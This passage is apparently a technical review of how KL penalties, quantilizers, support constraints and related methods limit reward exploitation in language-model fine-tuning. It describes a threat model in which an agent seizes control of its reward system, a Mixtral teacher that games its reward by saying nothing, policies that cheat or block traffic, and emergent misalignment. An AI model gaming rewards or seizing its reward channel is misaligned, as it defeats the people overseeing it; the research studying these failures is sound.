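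The theorem alone does not show that the strategy is harmful, so Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent can get nearly maximal reward only through something like seizing control of the system that sets its reward and stopping people from interfering. They consider this plausible for a very capable agent in the real world. If the highest reward instead required a brilliant proof that no person would write, the same theorem would show that the penalty does not prevent the agent from writing it.

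The theorem also concerns an ideal planner. With L = 300, the imitator might produce the strategy only once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, so trial-and-error training that samples from the imitator would never find it. An agent that could work out the strategy by reasoning would not have to find it by chance.

### More data and a different distance

The amount of human data affects the limit only through the complexity of the events that have not yet happened, which tend to take more bits to describe as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as the events. Reaching step one trillion, for example, has never happened before but takes few bits to describe, and there is always a later number with a short description.

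Such a number may be very large, however. A system that runs for a year will never reach step 10¹⁰⁰, so the result does not guarantee that a simple new event will occur during any realistic deployment. Cohen and colleagues' comparison with self-driving cars is more relevant in practice, because developers still find that the cars encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

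Total variation distance would be a worse basis for a limit than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise expected reward, even if the base model copies people perfectly. With a limit of 0.05, the policy can move 5 percentage points of probability from its lowest-scoring behaviour to the highest-scoring strategy, even if people would never use that strategy. A KL budget would rule out moving probability to a strategy people would never use.

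### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model shows a similar weakness. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model much weaker than today's best, to play a student in a conversation, and trained a policy on top of the same model to play the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

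The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a setting that worked. When the penalty was weak enough for the teacher to learn, it became too small to matter once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy. They therefore built the policy so that it could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and slowly raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats during training.

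The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges used so few tokens that many fitted into one conversation. The 20-nat teacher used much of its budget in the first few replies to establish the pattern. After that, the base model assigned silence a high probability, so continuing added very little divergence. This teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat teacher didn't have enough budget for that switch and produced silence less reliably, but it used nearly all its budget on the same strategy.

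GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the first teacher in each pair.

| Pair | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher and 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers also continued training with conversations twice as long, keeping the total budgets the same. The average divergence per token fell, but the policy gave empty replies about as often as before with the 10-nat budget and more often with the 20-nat budget. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy behaves like its base model.

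Cohen and colleagues think the teacher moved further from real human text than from the base model. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept saying nothing after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Their estimate is a guess about the training data, and blank turns may be more common than they suppose because web text includes damaged transcripts with missing lines.

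The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out and make it dominant at a small KL divergence. Another step in the theory is that strategies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions, because a program can specify them as "maximise the reward". Cohen and colleagues state that they did not verify this step. Silence does not test it, because silence would be just as simple if it earned no reward.

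The missing step may be where real models differ most from the ideal imitator. Solomonoff induction gives weight to a short program even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. A language model can't search exhaustively for the best strategy, so it may give almost no probability to the strategy such a search would find. As models become better at planning, they may be able to represent an agent that pursues reward ruthlessly and predict its next action, in which case the theorem would describe them better.

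The evidence is also limited to one environment and six trained teachers, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. For each policy, they trained only a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. They did not compare familiar situations with new ones, so they did not test whether novelty makes the problem worse. The harm was mild, since at worst the teacher ignored a student.

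### Would a cutoff do better?

A support constraint blocks a bad action only if the imitator's probability of taking that action is below the constraint's cutoff. Otherwise the policy can take the action every time without penalty, whereas a KL penalty would at least discourage this.

The right cutoff is hard to choose in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a control room faces a new kind of emergency, and the imitator gives 100 possible actions a probability of 1 per cent each, although people would consider only ten of them. Any cutoff would permit either all 100 actions or none. The probabilities don't distinguish actions that people sometimes take from those the imitator is merely uncertain about.

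A cutoff on single tokens would stop an abrupt change of strategy. If the policy used all 20 nats on one token, that token would have a probability of about two in a billion under the base model. But the policy could spread the change over ten tokens with probabilities of about 0.14 each, which all pass a cutoff of 0.05. Each unlikely token makes the next one more likely, just as each silent exchange made further silence more likely in the Mixtral experiment. A cutoff on whole plans would catch the gradual change, but it would also exclude most ordinary long responses.

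The reference policy in Rudner and colleagues' robot experiments had the opposite problem, because it was too certain in unfamiliar states. Making it less certain would solve that problem but could also give more probability to actions people would never take.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduces an imitator that is less likely to act when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers to a person with the remaining probability.

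Suppose three equally plausible models predict what an operator will do when a pump fails.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a supervisor | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Restart the pump | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Disable the alarm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask a person | – | – | – | – | 0.3 |

A policy that always disables the alarm has a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats from the ordinary average, but an infinite one from the pessimistic imitator.

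Cohen and colleagues propose using this pessimistic imitator as the reference for a KL budget. If the plausible set contains the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. For example, such a policy never disables the alarm if people never would.

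A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as probable as it, including itself, where α is a parameter the developer sets. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A developer who wants 99 per cent confidence would set α to w/100, but the developer doesn't know w and has to estimate it.

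Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. If there are A possible actions, the cubes of its probabilities of asking, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because α must be smaller than w, this limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. The authors tested the method on a toy problem in which an imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. If every model starts with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ requests for this problem, far more than the imitator made.

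The proof requires the set of possible models to include an exact model of the people, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, so nobody has tested the proposal at that scale. An obvious approximation is to train several models and use their lowest probabilities, but if the models all share the same mistake, their probabilities will not differ and the imitator will not query the people.

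The remedy can also block useful discoveries. A new treatment for malaria might require steps that, according to one plausible model, no scientist would take. The pessimistic imitator would give those steps zero probability, even though people could easily recognise the treatment as good once they saw it. It could ask for help, but people can't demonstrate a step they don't know. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but acknowledge that it could limit more radical advances.

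### Limiting the increase in probability

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is another way to restrict the policy. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes it as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the base distribution's.

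Quantilization restricts rare behaviour much more tightly than a KL penalty does, although Cohen and colleagues call the two closely related. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base distribution and can raise the probability of a strategy from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. A KL limit of 4.6 nats allows a policy to use the same strategy up to about 38 per cent of the time.

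Suppose the ideal imitator gives the reward-maximising strategy a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. A quantilizer that chooses among whole lifetime plans would keep that probability negligible, because it can raise a plan's probability by at most a fixed factor. The same limit would apply to a proof that the imitator would produce with probability one in a million. The protection disappears if the quantilizer chooses again at every step, because the factors multiply. Ten choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a plan ten billion times as likely, which is one reason MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

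*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Suppose the stated reward omits part of the true reward, and this missing part is never positive. If human demonstrations lose at most k points on average through the missing part, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these conditions. Carey shows that if the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might avoid ordinary actions whose benefits the stated reward ignores.

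Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, the reward for a hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, so ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean and fall over. The quantilizers achieved a better true score than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. A shortage of good examples may have contributed, since one of those tasks was pinball, and the top 1 per cent of the 380 recorded games is only about four games.

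## Experiments on reward exploitation under different constraints

Reward overoptimization occurs when true quality falls while the imperfect reward used in training keeps rising. Tracking it with human judges is expensive because they must rate new responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model whose scores defined true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

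The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. By this formula, the gold score is back at its starting level when d is e times its value at the peak, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. For best-of-N sampling the formula was d · (a − b · d), and the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

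Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, a penalised run that settled at a given KL divergence had about the same gold score as an unpenalised run at that divergence, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved but did not steer it away from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

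### Other training methods and more data

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless found the same rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of β, which sets the strength of the penalty. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. With weak penalties, the models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

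The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and deteriorated almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. The two findings are compatible because in DPO the policy's own probabilities define an implied reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Larger reward models were also harder to exploit in the earlier experiments.

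How much divergence is worth allowing depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed quality. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about any others. If all of them are possible answers to the prompt, the average gain is at most

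√( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2M) } )

standard deviations, where K is the KL budget in nats. Raising K above ln(1 + 2M) does not raise this limit. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million response certain would take about 500,000 relevant comparisons to justify.

This analysis ignores the ability of real reward models to generalise from one response to another. But the predicted growth with M fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1 per cent for M itself. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent. The researchers selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so they did not test whether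 reinforcement learning follows the same law.

### When a few responses are enormously overrated

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that limit. Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time but very occasionally gives a response that the reward model wildly overrates.

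Suppose the reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t². A policy that gives such responses a fraction 10/t of the time, and otherwise follows the base model, gains about 10 points or more of average reward. The table compares the policy's KL divergence from the base model in this case and in a light-tailed case, where the probability is e^(−t).

| Size of the error, t | How often the policy exploits it | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
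|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 1 billion | 1 time in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the reward gain while making the penalty arbitrarily small, whatever the value of β. True quality stays close to the base model's because nearly all of the policy's responses are ordinary.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may never find them. In the middle row, the base model gives a suitable response once in a trillion attempts. The problem also disappears if the reward has an upper limit, as when a checker awards 0 or 1.

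Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from a chat model scores that were close to normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The highest-scoring string they found in a separate search was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

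However, light-tailed errors alone do not make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. But quality eventually fell in the gold-model experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which its score predicts quality less accurately.

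### A chi-squared penalty on responses

Chi-squared preference optimisation, Huang and colleagues' method for combining chi-squared and KL divergence, changes one line of DPO. DPO treats β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the policy's implied reward for a response y, where π₀ is the base model, and trains the policy to give preferred responses higher implied rewards than rejected ones. The new method adds the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) to its logarithm before multiplying by β. If a response has become 100 times as likely as under the base model, its implied reward is 104.6β instead of 4.6β. The same evidence that a response is good therefore raises its probability much less than in DPO.

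An example adapted from their paper shows what this protects against. Half the time, the base model gives an adequate answer, worth 0.5. It gives unusual answer A about once in 2,000 attempts, and unusual answer B equally often. One of these is excellent and worth 1, while the other is worth 0, as are all the model's remaining answers. If 1,000 pairs of the model's answers are compared, there is a 13.5 per cent chance that neither A nor B ever appears, in which case the reward model has no data showing which of the two is excellent.

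If a worthless unusual answer is wrongly estimated to be excellent, the best policy under DPO's objective at β = 0.05 gives it about 96 per cent of the time. The best policy under the chi-squared version gives it about 0.5 per cent of the time and the adequate answer about 99 per cent. These probabilities are the same if the estimate is right, so the chi-squared version also gives up most of the benefit of a useful discovery. It gives the excellent answer only about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent under DPO.

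Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
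| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, DPO and the chi-squared version performed nearly equally, with a difference within the noise. The chi-squared version did much better when training ran too long or the penalty was too weak. At the same β, it kept the policy much closer to the base model in KL divergence, so some of its advantage may come simply from a stronger penalty. DPO with a larger β might have closed part of the gap.

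### A penalty on the states an agent reaches

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a very different situation. In a diabetes treatment simulation, for example, giving slightly less insulin at each step can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalises divergence between the states two policies visit and the actions they take over time, rather than between their choices in each state.

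They assume that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. If C is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of states and actions, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · C ) ],

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations. If C is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 1. If C is 25, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

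This divergence has no exact formula in a complex environment, so the researchers estimate it by training a second network to distinguish the states and actions of the two policies. They tested the method in four simulations with flawed rewards. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed, and an unrestrained policy learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could drive faster. The table gives median true rewards over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

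| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Each penalty prevented the worst exploitation. In glucose control, nearly all the further improvement came from penalising divergence in states, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. The choice of divergence made a large difference only in the tomato task.

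For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalising states is the same as penalising actions. The RLHF experiment therefore compared only KL and chi-squared penalties, which gave scores of 16.81 and 16.94. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is small compared with the drop that both penalties prevented. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between states and actions to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

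### A support constraint in RLHF

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the support constraints of offline reinforcement learning to language models. It defines the supported region by the responses used to train the reward model, not by the base model. A token is supported if a model of those responses gives it a positive probability, given the text so far. Because a softmax model gives every token a positive probability, a working version needs a small cutoff.

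This region can exclude tokens the base model uses often and include others it rarely uses. It is meant to cover the text that the reward model can score reliably. To estimate it, Dai and colleagues keep the part of the reward model that predicts the next token and train it on the same data as the part that gives the score.

They first checked whether the proxy is more reliable on responses that contain only supported tokens. They paired responses from RLHF training with responses from the initial model and compared the proxy's preferences with those of a gold model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91 per cent of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on only 58.10 per cent when they contained unsupported tokens, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

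The training method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, changes the values that PPO learns for partial responses. It assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token the policy picks. Earlier choices that tend to lead to unsupported tokens lose value too. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as they would be without the constraint, so the method doesn't favour the more common ones.

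The main experiments used Alpaca-7B as the policy. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 30,000 pairs to train proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Under the support constraint, the gold score rose along with the proxy score for all three proxies and ended higher than with any other method. Most of the other methods, which included a KL penalty and combinations of four reward models, led to overoptimization.

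The constrained policy kept improving at KL divergences where KL-penalised policies had already begun to get worse. This qualifies the earlier finding that the gold score depends only on the KL divergence. The score also depends on the direction in which the policy moves, which a constraint can influence.

The success of a cutoff on single tokens is somewhat surprising, given how little it restricts long responses. In these experiments, unsupported tokens became much more common as overoptimization set in, so excluding them helped. The cutoff should help less against an exploit made of ordinary tokens. The proxy still ranked about a quarter of the pairs with only supported tokens differently from the gold model, and the cutoff does not correct those errors.

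Gold models are also imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues found that theirs could be exploited with enough optimisation, so they did not train a policy directly on it. A method that raises the gold score may therefore still teach behaviour that people would dislike. The experiments by Gao, Huang, Dai and their colleagues also used small policies, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, that wrote single replies. Gao and colleagues caution that their laws may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

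### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment.

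Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to imitate thousands of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The penalty, with a weight of 0.1, measured how far the model's next-token probabilities on these examples diverged from the original model's. This was supervised training, so the model did not have to discover the harmful answers by sampling. The table shows how often a judge model rated the trained model's answers as misaligned. Each figure comes from a single run.

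| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed over 90 per cent of the broad misalignment, although it was never computed on the model's answers to general questions. It reduced the behaviour in the training examples by only 31 to 62 per cent. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues which found the defence fragile, because a little training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

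The KL penalty's effect on useful learning varied greatly between tasks. In one benign task, the model had to simplify algebraic expressions in which the usual operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three versions with swapped meanings. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0 to 1 per cent, the same as before training. But on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per cent without it. In a separate test, reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent without a penalty and to 87.7 per cent with one.

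The penalty's effect on the optimum does not easily explain the complete failure on the changed operators. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million. If the code measures the training loss and the penalty on the same per-token scale, the optimum at a penalty weight of 0.1 still gives that token a probability of about 68 per cent. The failure may instead come from the path that training took or from how the code scaled the penalty.

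Adding well-chosen safe examples worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues selected ordinary answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. Mixing in 5 per cent of such data reduced broad misalignment by about 94 per cent on average, and the model still learned the changed operators and the narrow harmful behaviour. But it gave incoherent answers to 11 to 15 per cent of general questions, compared with 0.5 to 2.3 per cent under the KL penalty.

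### Exploits the base model already uses

A policy can exploit some flaws in a reward model while staying close to the base model. For example, reward models often favour long answers, and base models already write plenty of them. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the policy's implied reward when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a tightly constrained model relies on simple features such as length because it has little room to learn subtler ones. Blocking tokens that are unlikely under the base model wouldn't prevent this either, since a rambling answer can consist entirely of common words.

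The untrained Qwen model gave misaligned answers to about 3 per cent of the coding questions, so always giving such answers would add only 3.5 nats of divergence. For general questions the rate was 0.08 per cent, or 7.1 nats. Both divergences fit within a 10-nat budget, and both rates would pass a cutoff of one in 10,000 on the total probability of such answers. The teacher that learned to say nothing likewise exploited a pattern its base model would readily continue. A constraint strict enough to exclude answers the base model gives 3 per cent of the time would also exclude many of its less common good answers.

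## Experiments that loosen, reset or remove the KL penalty

The cleanest way to test whether a KL penalty limits discovery is to change only β between training runs. *AGPO* (2026) does this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and rewards from a checker. The table shows its results averaged over five benchmarks. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds.

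| β | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.0005 | 43.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.001 | 42.5% | 77.0% |

Removing the penalty raised pass@1 by just over a point and pass@256 by less than half a point. The formula for the optimum suggests the effect should be small, because even at β = 0.001 the best policy can make a response about 10⁴³⁴ times as likely as it is under the base model. However, AGPO is an unusual algorithm that learns mainly from wrong answers, and its performance declined after hundreds of updates without a penalty.

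*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising β in GRPO to 0.04, the original setting in the open-source training library TRL, delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy. At this β, the optimal policy can multiply a solution's probability by at most exp(1/0.04), or about 72 billion. If the base model produced a correct solution once in a million samples, the optimal policy would produce it more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The lower accuracy therefore probably comes from slower learning rather than from a limit on the optimal policy.

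*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) compared training without a KL penalty to training with β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. The penalty helped the model keep solving problems the base model could already solve, but limited further gains. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) found that lower values of β gave better and more stable results on mathematics problems, although its reference model was a modified version of the base model.

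*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With rewards between 0 and 1, that β lets the optimal policy raise an output's probability over the base model's by a factor of up to about 10⁴³⁴³, so the penalty must have worked by steadying the updates rather than by ruling out any outputs.

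Loosening the penalty is also harmful when training makes the model worse. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that had to move to a target viewpoint succeeded 24.8 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning. Training lowered this to 15.0 per cent at β = 0.05 and to 9.4 per cent with the looser penalty of β = 0.01.

A penalty does not reliably block unwanted behaviour either. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models memorise false statements from their own responses. In a test on one dataset, adding a KL penalty reduced this memorisation by only 0.52 points on average.

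The effect of the KL penalty also depends on the source of the reward. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a model trained on number puzzles improved steadily without a KL penalty (β = 0) when the reward was always correct. With a learned reward model, a strong penalty blocked learning and a weak one let performance fall. *(N,K)-Puzzle* proposes a support constraint instead, which allows only the tokens that make up most of the reference model's probability at each step.

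### Relaxing the penalty where the base model is unsure

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) kept the penalty but weakened it at tokens where the base model was uncertain. They taught a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out each step. They then trained it on longer numbers using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

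Success on the longer numbers depended on a few "critical tokens", and the final answer was wrong whenever the model got one of them wrong. For example, when the model copied out a number with one more digit than it had seen before, it sometimes closed the bracket where it should have written a comma and continued.

The base model was also less certain at these tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues measure certainty as

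J = (H_max − H) / H_max,

where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and H_max is its largest possible value. J is 1 when the model is sure of the next token and 0 when it considers all tokens equally likely. The modified penalty multiplies the KL term at each token by Jᵏ, with k = 150 in the main experiment.

For the model trained on up to seven digits, J was on average 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. A J of 0.87 gives a multiplier of less than one billionth, while a J of 0.999 gives a multiplier of 0.86. The penalty therefore almost disappears at the critical tokens and stays near full strength where the model is sure.

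Vassoyan and colleagues then trained this model on eight-digit numbers. The probability of the right critical token often fell back to its starting value under the standard penalty, but rose and stayed high under the modified one. The model was also more accurate with the modified penalty. The size of the gain is uncertain, because a further comparison over nine random seeds found only a slight improvement with wide error margins.

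The experiment provides little evidence about very rare behaviour, because before reinforcement learning the model already solved 49 per cent of additions of two eight-digit numbers, and 69 per cent when one number could be shorter. The experiment also used a KL weight of 5, far higher than in current recipes. If the code measured reward and penalty on the same scale, a token's odds could grow by a factor of at most exp(1/5), or 1.22, so a probability of 0.5 could rise only to about 0.55.

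Some penalty still seems to have helped, since performance dropped drastically when the researchers raised k to 10,000. At that setting, even a J of 0.999 gives a multiplier of about 0.00005, so almost no penalty remains anywhere.

### Replacing the reference model during training

Developers can also loosen a penalty by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did. ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, relies on these resets. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 3,000 updates on tasks from five domains. NVIDIA reset the reference every 200 to 500 updates, or when the KL divergence spiked or progress stalled.

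Resets turn a fixed limit into a moving one. If the first stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies each response's probability by exp(r(y)/β), up to rescaling. That policy becomes the new reference, and the second stage multiplies by the same factor again. After K stages the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(K · r(y)/β),

which is the best policy under a single penalty of weight β/K. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ceiling grows from exp(1/β) to exp(K/β). The table uses β = 0.1.

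| Stages completed | Total ceiling | Success rate from 1 in a million | Success rate from 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 times | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 2 | 485 million times | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | about 11 trillion times | over 99.9% | 91% |

With a reset every 200 to 500 updates, a run of 3,000 updates has between 6 and 15 stages, so the original base model soon places almost no limit on the optimal policy. Training still has to sample a behaviour before it can reinforce it.

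Resets weaken the protection against cheating in the same way. In the earlier example of an honest solution and a rarer cheat with a slightly higher reward, β = 0.1 kept the honest solution about 37,000 times as likely as the cheat. After 12 stages at that β, the cheat is more likely.

NVIDIA reports that both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising over thousands of updates to its ProRL models, and that these models had strong pass rates on tasks where the starting model had always failed. Independent measurements are a better test of the second claim, because whether a model "always failed" depends on how many attempts it was given.

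These results do not show how much the resets contributed, because the recipe also allowed larger increases in token probabilities, penalised long answers part of the time and trained on more varied tasks for longer than usual. It discarded any prompt on which every attempt in a group failed, so progress on a task the model had never solved had to start with a rare success or with transfer from other tasks.

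### References that follow the policy

In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) change the reference gradually. They argue that the KL penalty to the base model conflicts with PPO's clipping around the current policy, because fewer policies are close to both as the current policy moves away from the base model.

Their method splits a KL penalty of total weight β between two models, with a share α on the base model π₀ and the rest on the current policy π_t. They show that this equals a single penalty on divergence from a blend of the two, proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). They tested two versions on 1,000 prompts from a helpfulness dataset, with another language model as the judge.

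| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO with a KL penalty | 80.9% | – |
| Two KL penalties, no clipping | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two KL penalties and clipping | 90.4% | 60.4% |

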